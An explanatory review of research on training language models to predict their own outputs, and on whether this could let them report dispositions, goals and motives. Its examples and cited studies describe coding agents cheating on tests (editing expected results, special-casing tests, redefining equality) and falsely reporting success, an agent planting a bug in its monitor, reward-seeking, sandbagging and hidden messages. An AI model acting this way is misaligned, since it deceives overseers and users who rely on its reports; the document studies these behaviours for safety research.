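# Can training a language model to predict its own outputs teach it to report its goals and motives?

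## What self-prediction training is, and the kinds of self-knowledge it might give

Self-prediction training teaches a language model to answer questions about what it would do. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a text and produces a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it produces depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further on smaller collections of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Each example pairs an input with a desired answer, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. An instruction typed into a chat affects only that conversation and doesn't change the weights.

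In self-prediction training, researchers run a model, record some fact about what it did, and fine-tune it to give that fact as the answer to a question about itself. In most other fine-tuning, a person or another program supplies the desired answers. The recorded facts are usually small, such as the second letter of a reply. The method is interesting because developers would like to ask larger questions, about what goals a model has and why it acts as it does. Those answers are very hard to read from the weights, so asking the model would be easier if it could learn to report them.

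### The training procedure

Later work builds on a procedure from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In one example, the researchers ask the model to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If the model answers "Fuji", a short script extracts the second character, "u". The researchers then write a new training example with "u" as the desired answer to a question that is roughly "Suppose you were asked to complete this sentence. What would be the second character of your response?" The model cannot see its earlier answer when it receives this question.

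Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such examples, built from six collections of prompts: sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of countries or colours, multiple-choice science questions, and small dilemmas about wealth and power. The properties included the first, second or third character or word of the answer, whether it began with a vowel, whether a number was even, and whether the chosen option belonged to a given set. To produce the labels, the researchers ran the model at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable next word, and a script computed the properties from its answers without human judgement.

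Two restrictions keep the task from becoming trivial. First, the questions ask for a property of the answer, because a model could handle "What would your answer be?" by simply answering the prompt. Second, the model must reply without chain-of-thought (written reasoning before the answer), since it could otherwise write out its answer and count the letters. A model that succeeds under these conditions may be using *self-simulation*, which means computing its answer internally and then identifying the property of that answer before producing a word. This mechanism is a conjecture, and the training does not require it.

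Scoring works the same way as labelling. The researchers ask the fine-tuned model a new hypothetical question, run the same model on the actual prompt in a separate conversation, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. The predictions have to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, because a model that produces even numbers 80% of the time can score 80% by always predicting "even". Fine-tuning can also change the behaviour being predicted, so the actual answer has to come from the fine-tuned model, not the one that supplied the labels. On short answers, the training improved accuracy, including on collections of prompts that it had not used.

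### Training on what people can check

Shortly before self-prediction training was developed, Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, asked how anyone could find out whether an AI system has desires, feels pain or is conscious. We can ask people about these things, but a language model's *self-report*, meaning any statement it makes about its own behaviour, goals or internal states, is poor evidence. The model learned from text full of people saying they want things, and the people who rated its answers during later training may have rewarded or discouraged such statements.

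They proposed training models on questions about themselves whose answers people can check, then asking them questions whose answers people cannot check. The checkable questions include how accurate the model is on some topic, which tools it can use, and whether it wrote a given passage. Another is "What would your response to question Q be?", the simplest form of self-prediction. The uncheckable questions include whether the model has things it wants or needs, whether there are inputs it tries to seek out or avoid, and why.

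The approach depends on self-knowledge carrying over from the first list to the second, and Perez and Long argue that it might. A model has already learned concepts like "uncertainty" and "desire" from text, and training on the first list teaches it to apply some of them to itself. If it then correctly applies others that the training left out, for instance when it has to say which part of a text influenced its answer, they argue it is reasonable to hope that it will also apply "desire" to itself correctly. They would therefore withhold whole categories of questions during training and use them as a test. Success would be stronger evidence the more the withheld category differed from the ones used in training.

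Perez and Long were not confident that this would work. A model facing an unfamiliar question about itself might give the kind of answer that people tend to write or that raters tended to like. Some of the checkable questions are also harder to check than others. One is "Why did you answer the way you did?", and they concede that true answers to questions about internal processes are harder to obtain, and that getting more of them would take advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

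Binder and colleagues extended the hope from moral status to safety, suggesting that one could ask a model about its objectives and catch dangerous ones before release. They added in a footnote that models might be able to predict their behaviour in concrete scenarios but not articulate general objectives. To judge how different those two abilities are, we need to specify exactly what a model is being asked and what would make its answer true.

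### What a self-report can be about

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, change them and run programs. In a hypothetical example, an agent is asked to fix a program that fails some of its tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program gives the right results. The agent tries a few repairs without success. It then changes the expected results in the test file to match what the faulty program produces, and reports that all tests pass.

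In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing an expected value from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, and the leading models of 2025 often did. One might want such an agent to report at least six different things about itself.

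A **surface property** is a feature that can be read off one short output. If $y$ is the model's output for a prompt, a surface property is a simple function $g(y)$, such as the second character of $y$ or whether $y$ is an even number. For the coding agent, it might be the first word of its reply. Researchers can get the true answer by running the model and applying $g$, without having to interpret the output.

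**A property of a long output or of a sequence of actions** has the same formal definition as a property of the next few words. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines both as the average value of $g$ over the next $K$ words that the model might produce, with $K$ small for one and very large for the other. In practice, though, whether the agent will edit the test file depends on what it finds in the project and which repairs fail, and none of that has happened yet when someone asks. To find the true answer, researchers can let the agent work on a copy of the project and compare the test file before and after. If the sampling of words involves chance, the agent may edit the file in six runs out of ten, and the right answer to "Will you edit the tests?" is then a probability of about 60%. A script can detect a changed file, but some long-run properties, such as whether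 a long conversation was manipulative, need someone to judge them.

**A disposition** is how often a model behaves in a certain way across a class of situations. Let $g(y_i)$ be 1 if the agent cheats on task $i$ and 0 if it does not. Its disposition over a class of $n$ tasks is then the rate

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(y_i).$$

How often a model does something can depend heavily on the class of situations being measured. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks taken from large software projects and on 2.9% of self-contained programming puzzles whose tests they had altered in the same way. On another version of the puzzles, stricter wording in the prompt cut its rate from 92% to 1%. The question "How often do you cheat on tests?" therefore has a true answer only if the tasks and instructions are specified. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) splits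 each evaluation into conditions and measures a rate for each. In its test of sycophancy, a condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. Because each measured rate is itself an estimate from a limited number of trials, the paper also estimates how well a perfect predictor could score given the noise.

**A decision weight** is how much a given attribute of the options counts in a model's choices. When someone chooses between two flats, ceiling height may count for a lot and distance from the park for little. The usual way to recover such weights is to collect many choices between pairs of options and fit a logistic regression. If option $a$ has attributes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and option $b$ has $b_1, b_2, \dots$, the regression assumes that

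$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \beta_i (a_i - b_i)}}$$

and finds the values of $\beta_i$ that fit the choices best. Those values are the decision weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this method to check weights that they had planted themselves. They drew five random weights for each kind of decision, fine-tuned models on example choices that followed from them, and then estimated from fresh choices which weights the models had actually taken on.

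One could have the coding agent choose between pairs of finished repairs that differ in whether the tests pass, whether the program meets the specification, and how much code has changed. Its choices could then be used to estimate how much weight it gives each attribute. Two agents might edit tests equally often even though one gives great weight to passing tests and the other mainly to keeping the change small. The weights would distinguish these agents, so they help show what lies behind the behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues make a related criticism of self-prediction, that a model able to predict its output may not be able to report what produced it. However, the weights are only as good as the assumption that the attributes' effects simply add up, and they don't show why the agent values passing tests so much.

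**A goal** is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about even when the circumstances and the available means change. We can test for one by blocking the model's usual method and seeing whether it finds another. Zhong and colleagues came close to doing this in their coding experiments when they made the tests read-only. Agents could no longer cheat by editing the tests, but some still cheated by writing programs that recognised the particular test and returned the result needed to pass, or by redefining "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. "Getting the tests to pass" describes these agents' goal better than "editing the tests" does. But when agents could stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5's goal of passing the tests may therefore be weak, or its goal may be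 something broader, like bringing the task to an acceptable end. The answer depends on which variations one tries, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

**A motive** is the reason a model pursues a goal or takes an action, including whether it wants the goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. Our coding agent might have misread the task. The failing test in the altered benchmarks really is wrong, so the agent could think it was correcting an error, despite the instruction to leave the tests alone. It might instead be seeking reward, having learned in training that passing tests earns a high score. Or it might mean harm and want the faulty program to be used. *why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a similar agent, caught putting a bug into the code that monitors it, and observes that a scheming model and a confused one need very different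 fixes.

The most workable standard is that one of these explanations is true if changing the motive it names would change the behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested reward-seeking this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards finishing the task no matter what, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task where finishing meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken before safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. Its belief about the grader evidently had a large effect on its behaviour. As Højmark and colleagues point out,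 though, the test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues reward to protect some other aim, because both would respond this way.

Other counterfactual tests point to causes that fit none of the three explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, another Alignment Forum post, describes how Kimi K2 Thinking often copied the answers to its practice problems into what was supposed to be a general method. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so, and the post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity inside the network that grows stronger as a task goes badly and rises over the turns before a model cheats. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, although the link between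 the pattern and cheating was not the same in every model they studied. If something like this causes the coding agent's behaviour, then "I misread the task", "I wanted the reward" and "I meant harm" would all be false reports.

An agent could correctly predict its first word, its edit to the test file and how often it makes such edits, and we still wouldn't know which motive explains its behaviour. Several motives can fit the same behaviour, which makes any report about them hard to check.

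### A question that sounds like one about motives

The wording of a question can hide its target. One of Binder and colleagues' training questions uses a dilemma about raising prices. Option A is to raise them, and option B is that doing so would be unfair to customers. The model picks a letter. The hypothetical question is then "Did you choose the more wealth-seeking option?"

The label for this question is "true" if the model picked A in a single multiple-choice answer and "false" if it picked B, even though the question seems to ask what the model wants. Every label would stay the same if the question were "Did you choose option A?" To answer correctly, a model has to predict one letter and recognise which option is about making money. Recognising the option requires some understanding of the dilemma, which any competent reader could supply. The label is the same whether the model picks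 A because it likes money, because it prefers whichever option comes first, or because it expects the user to approve, so the question tests knowledge of a surface property, as defined above.

With more data of the right kind, researchers can measure more than a model's answer to a single dilemma. The share of wealth-seeking choices over many such dilemmas measures a disposition. If the dilemmas also vary the size of the profit, the harm to customers and the order of the options, a regression can estimate a decision weight for profit. These two quantities have different true answers, and training on single letters uses neither as a label. To test a claim that a model has learned to report its values, one therefore has to check how the researchers computed the label.

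### How the training could generalise

Self-prediction training would be of little use if the model learned only the answers it was trained on. The training can generalise in several ways, which are easy to confuse because people describe all of them as generalising to new questions.

The most modest kind of generalisation is to new prompts. For example, a model learns to predict the second character of its completions of Wikipedia sentences, and is then asked to predict the second character of its answer when it continues a sequence of animals. Binder and colleagues tested this with six collections of prompts for training and six others for testing, using the same properties in both. Generalising to new properties goes a step further, as when a model trained on second characters has to say whether its answer would rhyme with "cat". A third kind involves longer horizons, where the property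 may be familiar but the output grows from a word to a story or an hour of work on a software project. A fourth involves a different kind of target, moving from properties of single outputs to rates, weights, goals or motives. The word *transfer* is best kept for improvement on a kind of question that was absent from training, which excludes cases where only the prompts are new.

Perez and Long's proposal needs the last of these, and success with new prompts does not imply that a model has it. A model that self-simulates could handle any number of unfamiliar prompts by computing a short answer and inspecting it. That skill gives it no obvious way to find out how often it cheats across a thousand projects, let alone why. The limited evidence suggests that a model can gain one ability without the other. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Training on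 single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about rates. Training on rates improved reports of rates, but it did not help the models predict their rates when shown the exact test questions.

Naphade and colleagues found a similar unevenness in models that had no special training in self-prediction. Llama 3.3 70B did best of the models they compared at predicting a given word of its own output (60.4%) and at predicting which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. But it scored only 42% at identifying which of several questions had produced one of its answers, well behind Grok 4.1 Fast at 61%. Because these results compare different models, they can't show how training one skill would affect another, but they give little reason to expect self-knowledge to be a single ability that improves all at once.

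Success on one target also doesn't require success on the one before it. People often know that they tend to put off unpleasant work without being able to say what they will do next Tuesday. A model might likewise have learned a correct general description of itself but be unable to predict any particular long answer. Failure to predict long outputs therefore wouldn't settle whether it can report a disposition or a goal, so each target needs its own experiment.

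## Predicting features of a short answer

The founding result on self-prediction concerns surface properties of a model's answers. Binder and colleagues released it in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. These models are now old, and a replication on newer ones followed in 2026.

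The researchers tested the trained models on six sets of prompts left out of training. A model had to finish a sentence from a story, give the next animal or English word in a list, answer an exam question, or choose in a dilemma about short-term profit or self-preservation. Most of these tasks resemble something in the training set.

The properties stayed the same. The question changed slightly only in the dilemmas, where it could be about the short-sighted option instead of the wealth-seeking one used in training. The main results therefore concern new prompts. The researchers tested new properties separately, with much less success.

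### How accurate the predictions became

Training raised average accuracy on the new prompts from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

Some of this improvement has little to do with self-knowledge. Before training, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. After training, the models nearly always answered. OpenAI's models could not be expected to reach perfect accuracy, because they sometimes give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0.

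The averages combine some very different tasks. This table gives accuracy on the new prompts, before and after training, for two of the models.

| Property of the answer | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
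| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Which side of a dilemma | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among a given set of options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so the scores in the lower rows are less impressive than they look. Before training, GPT-4o scored 40.4% on even numbers, which is below chance, presumably because of the refusals. The second character is a better test because it has many possible values, so predicting it correctly half the time requires information about the answer.

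### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

A model could reach 49% by learning general patterns from its training examples. If Llama usually continues a list of animals with a large mammal, for example, another model trained on enough of Llama's answers could learn to predict this too, and Llama would need no special knowledge of itself to do so. Binder and colleagues therefore tested for *privileged access*, a model's advantage in predicting itself over another model trained on the same behavioural data.

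The researchers first trained Llama to predict itself. Because this training slightly changes Llama's behaviour, they collected new answers from the trained Llama and trained GPT-4o to answer the same kind of question about them. Both models then predicted what the trained Llama would do with new prompts. Llama got 48.5% right and GPT-4o got 31.8%, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o got 49.4% right and Llama got 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain these results, since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, and the researchers suspect that it was too weak to do the necessary reasoning internally.

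The researchers also ruled out three more mundane explanations. GPT-4o's low accuracy in predicting Llama wasn't due to a lack of examples, since it stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at around 35%. Nor was it due to the questions saying "you" when the answers came from a different model. In a check with GPT-4o predicting GPT-4, replacing "you" with "another model" raised accuracy only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy. Finally, the results held when the researchers resampled the test prompts so that the answers were about equally varied before and after training. This ruled out the explanation that training had made the models' behaviour more uniform and hence easier to predict.

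The trained models also picked up something that their labels did not contain. Each label recorded only the model's most probable answer. But imagine a model that, when asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model asked to predict that character should say "a" with a probability of 70%. To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 prompts and sampled 20 times for each, at a setting where chance affects the choice of words. They sorted the possible values of a property into $B$ groups according to how probable they were in the actual answers, and computed the mean absolute deviation

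$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |p_b - q_b|,$$

where $p_b$ is the average probability of the values in group $b$ in the model's behaviour and $q_b$ is their average probability in its predictions. A lower number is better.

Self-prediction training reduced Llama's deviation from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points for the second character in lists of animals. With training to predict another model, the deviation was still 21.3. GPT-4o improved on all four properties in this test, most of all on the dilemmas, where its deviation fell from 45.6 to 6.9. Llama's deviation on the dilemmas did not improve (24.8 before training and 25.3 after), so the result is less uniform than the headline example suggests.

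If a model had merely memorised facts about itself, its predictions would go out of date when its behaviour changed. To test this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had given to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It had not been trained on the new answers, which suggests that it was working them out afresh.

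GPT-4 gave a similar result (33.6% against 12.2%). Llama's result was weaker (30.4% against 19.5%), and when it was asked whether its choice fell within a given set of options, most of its predictions still matched the old behaviour. After training on more than about 1,000 of Claude's answers, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves, although early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the loss. A developer who wanted to keep the ability would probably have to train for it again after each change to the model.

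### Self-simulation, step by step

Binder and colleagues conjecture that self-simulation produces these results. A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom, each layer transforms what it receives from the one below, and a prediction of the next word or piece of a word comes out at the top. The model adds that word or piece to the text and goes through the stack again to produce the next one.

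Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". According to the conjecture, the lower layers process the quoted words much as they would if those words were the whole prompt, and by some layer $n$ the network has computed "Fuji". The next $k$ layers combine "Fuji" with the request for a second character to compute "u". The model then writes "u" without first writing "Fuji".

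This would explain why the predictions followed the change in behaviour. The same layers would produce "Fuji" both when the model predicts its answer and when it completes the sentence, so fine-tuning that changes the completion would change the prediction too. It would also explain the calibration, because at layer $n$ the network may hold several candidates with different strengths, such as "Fuji" and "Everest", and the later layers could apply the property to all of them.

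The conjecture also implies that a model should have trouble predicting anything far into its answer. Once the network has computed "Fuji", it has the third character as well as the first. But the third word of an answer depends on the first two, and the model normally makes a separate pass through its layers for each word. When it has to answer a hypothetical question immediately, it must compute all three words in a single pass. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy after training was 58.4% for the first character, 49.3% for the second and 38.7% for the third. For words, it was 61.6%, 15.1% and 8.6%. The other models' accuracy dropped just as steeply after the first word.

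All of this evidence is indirect. Later words are more varied, so they would be harder to predict with any method. The researchers measured only the models' outputs and left it to others to look for these steps inside a model with public weights, such as Llama.

### Whether this is knowledge of oneself

A sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still deny that they show self-knowledge, because the model could get these scores without representing itself. Perhaps training merely teaches it to ignore "Suppose you were asked" and treat the rest as an ordinary two-step question, in which it works out the next word and then gives that word's second character. Similarly, answering "Who was the mother of the 42nd US president?" requires first identifying Bill Clinton. The model's prediction would then match its behaviour because it works out the same answer both times, and a different model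 would score lower because it works out a different answer.

However, many of the prompts have no correct answer. Any well-read model can discover who Clinton's mother was, but the animal that comes after "sheep, lion, cow" depends only on what a particular model would say. To predict the second character of its answer, the model has to arrive at its own choice, and outside models trained on thousands of examples of its choices did much worse. The prediction therefore contains information about this model that the others lack. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the model has a stored description of itself, and Binder and colleagues don't claim that it does. They define introspection as reporting a fact about oneself that a stronger model with the same training data can't report, however the first model gets it. The sceptic's account and self-simulation may even describe the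 same process, in which case the dispute is mostly about what to call it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to the comparison between models. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their design and training text. A model generally predicts similar models better, and every model is most like itself. It could therefore predict its own outputs better than a very different model can, without having any special access to its own workings. A fairer test would compare it with a nearly identical model.

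To run such a comparison, Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including copies of one model, OLMo-2, that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. They used pairs of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, one grammatical and the other not, that differed in a single feature. A model's own preference can be computed from the probabilities that it gives to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

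They also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly its answers favoured one sentence over the other. A model's answers did not follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model, as they should have if it had special access to its own knowledge of grammar. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was about as high with the probabilities of copies that had a different random start. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words where no choice is correct.

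These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than the paper's title suggests. Song and colleagues did not train any model to predict itself, and Binder and colleagues had also found little self-knowledge before training. The questions also differed. Asking a model which sentence is better English is a question about English, so the model could reasonably give an answer that departs from its own habits. Song and colleagues add that larger or closed models might behave differently. In Binder and colleagues' favour, the versions of GPT-4o before and after training on the 1,000 answers from Claude were very similar, and the predictions matched the newer version better. But that test covered only prompts on which the two versions gave different answers, and the researchers did not train the older version to predict the newer one. A close relative of Llama trained on Llama's behaviour might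 have predicted it at least as accurately as Llama did (48.5%).

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) accepts part of each result. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, concludes that models predict themselves better than other models can because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. On this view, similarity helps explain the advantage, but the advantage is still real. But Lindsey holds that neither result demonstrates a mechanism by which a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. Lindsey would reserve the word "introspection" for reports on internal states and call what Binder and colleagues found "self-modeling" or "self-simulation". The distinction matters for whether models can learn to report their goals and motives, because predicting "given this prompt, I would answer B" is different from reporting the state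 that made the model choose B.

### Where the training failed

The researchers reported failures as well as successes, and the simplest failure was in predicting the third word of an answer. The models had been trained on this property, and the test differed only in using new prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy still rose only from 7.4% to 8.8%, which was no better than always guessing the most common word. The difficulty seems to be how far into the answer the word comes.

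In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues had also asked models to predict properties of longer outputs. One prompt asked for a detective story of about 500 words, and the model had to predict the main character's name. Another asked for a film review of under 100 words, and the model had to predict whether it would be positive or negative. A third asked for a short explanation of photosynthesis, and the model had to predict whether it would take up to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more. Most models did no better on properties like these than always guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this failure to generalise to longer outputs, since a model can hardly compose a whole story in one pass through its layers.

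The review is the most interesting of the three, because a model should be able to predict its verdict without composing the text. Someone who hates violent films knows roughly what they will say about the next one, and a model with a usable summary of its own tastes could do the same. These models may have lacked such a summary or been unable to use it, or their verdicts on unfamiliar films may have been close to arbitrary. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Later researchers have tested predictions of extended behaviour more thoroughly.

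Llama learned to predict its own sycophancy, but here it showed no privileged access. It had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user followed up with "Are you sure?" After training on this question, it was right 74.5% of the time on new sets of prompts, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. The tendency to back down may depend on things that anyone can see, such as how hard the question is. Of all the properties in the paper, this one comes closest to what a developer would want to know about a model, and on this evidence asking the model itself has no advantage over asking another one.

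The ICLR version also tests whether self-prediction training carries over to new properties. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict properties such as characters and options, and asked it three new questions: whether an opinion in the prompt would sway its answer, whether "Are you sure?" would change it, and whether the answer would be correct. They compared it with the original GPT-4o and a control model, which they had fine-tuned on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it learned the format without having to predict itself. All three models scored between about 47% and 55% on every question, with no significant benefit from self-prediction training. Together with Llama's 74.5% after direct practice, this suggests that a model can learn to predict its own sycophancy but does not pick up the ability from practice on second characters. The comparison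 is rough because it involves two different models.

Transfer to other kinds of self-knowledge was no better. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. GPT-4o scored 0.47 on it before any extra training, 0.48 after self-prediction training and 0.49 after the control training. The one clear gain was on the Predict Tokens task, in which a model predicts pieces of its own output. Self-prediction training raised that score from 0.26 to 0.41, while the control training left it at 0.26. However, this task is hardly a new kind of question, because it closely resembles the training.

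The remaining tests measured whether models could use self-knowledge, which is even further removed from predicting a letter. Developers would rather models failed these tests, because a model that can predict itself well might coordinate with its own copies, hide messages that only they can read (steganography), or deliberately underperform in a convincing way (sandbagging). On a task where copies had to settle on the same answer without communicating, self-prediction training raised GPT-4o's score from −0.05 to 0, which is still low. The trained model did worse than the control model at sandbagging. Its hidden messages escaped detection and reached their reader about one percentage point more often than the control's, which the researchers attributed to ordinary variation between training runs.

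## Predicting long answers and multi-step behaviour

A coding agent may read files, try repairs and run tests for an hour before it does anything that would worry a developer. To warn the developer beforehand, it would have to predict an action many steps ahead. Binder and colleagues' models mostly failed to predict even whether a film review they wrote would be positive, and there is a general argument that training can't improve such predictions much.

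### The case against long-range prediction

When a model has to reply immediately, it has only one pass through its layers to simulate itself, which is far too little computation to compose a whole story. Prediction is even harder for an agent, because its next action also depends on its environment. If a program crashes, the agent reacts to the error message, which it could only guess before running the program.

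Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a predictor names the agent's next action correctly 95% of the time, given that it was right about all the earlier ones. Its chance of getting 40 actions in a row right is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

A predictor with 99% accuracy per step has a 67% chance of getting all of 40 steps right, but less than a 1% chance for 500. These figures are probably too high, because it is easier to predict the next action with the latest test results in view than to predict an action 40 steps away. Randomness in the agent's behaviour also limits accuracy. If the agent's most common sequence of actions occurs in only one run out of ten, no predictor can name the exact sequence more than 10% of the time.

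### When the outcome is easier to predict than the path

This arithmetic applies to predicting exact sequences, which developers rarely need to do. They want to know, for example, whether the agent will edit the test file, and many different sequences lead to the same outcome. Similarly, someone who can't predict any of the moves in a chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner can still predict who will win.

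Suppose our coding agent tries up to ten repairs, each with an independent 20% chance of working, and edits the tests only if all ten fail. It will edit the tests in $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of runs. Anyone who knew the agent's rule and its success rate could work this out without predicting the outcome of any particular repair. The agent could do the same if it knew those two facts about itself.

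Long runs by real agents do seem regular enough to predict. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained simple classifiers to use an agent's actions and observations to tell successful runs of a task from failed ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on new runs of the same task. AUROC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second system, which also worked on unfamiliar tasks, made confident predictions long before a run ended. Both systems are outside observers, so their results are not evidence about the agent's self-knowledge.

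### Forecasting a choice that follows reasoning

Naphade and colleagues tested something closer to self-knowledge in their March 2026 benchmark, Introspect-Bench. They separate short-term from long-term prediction by how many words of output the predicted property depends on. In the long-term task, a model predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning at length.

Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas by combining a moral conflict, a relationship, a setting and a complication. One combination sets loyalty against truth in a workplace, with a sibling involved and a choice that nobody can undo. They kept the 196 dilemmas on which three other models disagreed most clearly. Each model then answered in three ways:

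- It reasoned step by step and gave a probability for each option. The average over ten attempts, $p$, is the behaviour to be predicted.
- Without reasoning, it predicted the probabilities that its "future self" would give after reasoning. Call this prediction $p'$.
- Without reasoning or any mention of a future self, it simply gave its probabilities. Call this gut answer $p^*$.

The gut answer is needed for comparison because a model whose reasoning never changes its mind could predict its conclusion perfectly by reporting its first reaction. To see which answer came closer to $p$, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

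$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. Suppose a model gives option A 90% after reasoning. An answer of 60% without reasoning has a divergence of about 0.23 (using natural logarithms), while a prediction of 80% has a divergence of about 0.04.

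For GPT-5.2, the average divergence was much lower for the predictions than for the gut answers, so the model had some information about where its reasoning would lead that its first reaction did not contain. Models' scores on this task ranged from 54.1% (Hermes 4 405B) to 70.3% (Llama 3.3 70B). Averaged over all the benchmark's tasks, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p = 0.021$). This is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder and colleagues' comparison, because the other models here were not trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting.

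None of these models had been trained in self-prediction for the benchmark, so the results are a baseline. The task is "long-term" only in a limited sense, because the reasoning, however long, ends in a choice between A and B, stated as a probability. The model takes no action and nothing unexpected happens. GPT-5.2's result could also be explained without much self-knowledge. If reasoning usually makes a model less certain about hard dilemmas, the model could predict its final answer more accurately than its gut answer does just by moving every probability towards 50%.

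Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a different model, Qwen3-32B. They compared the model's internal activity when it predicts its future choice with its activity when it gives a gut answer, and found that the two runs diverge at layer 60. At each layer, a language model uses *attention* to set how much it draws on each word so far. At layer 60, attention was more spread out when the model was predicting. In one example, the last position put 0.008 of its attention on itself, compared with 0.059 for the gut answer. When the researchers copied the spread-out pattern into the gut-answer run, it accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two options. They call the spreading "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it lets the model consider the dilemma more broadly, much as written reasoning would.

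That leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained. The prediction prompt is also longer, which might itself spread attention more widely. If the conjecture is right, asking for a prediction may make the model think harder about the dilemma rather than represent its future self. A more careful answer would be closer to the one it reaches after reasoning.

### Predicting success

Researchers have studied agents' forecasts about longer tasks mostly by asking the agents whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program. After each call, the researchers asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed.

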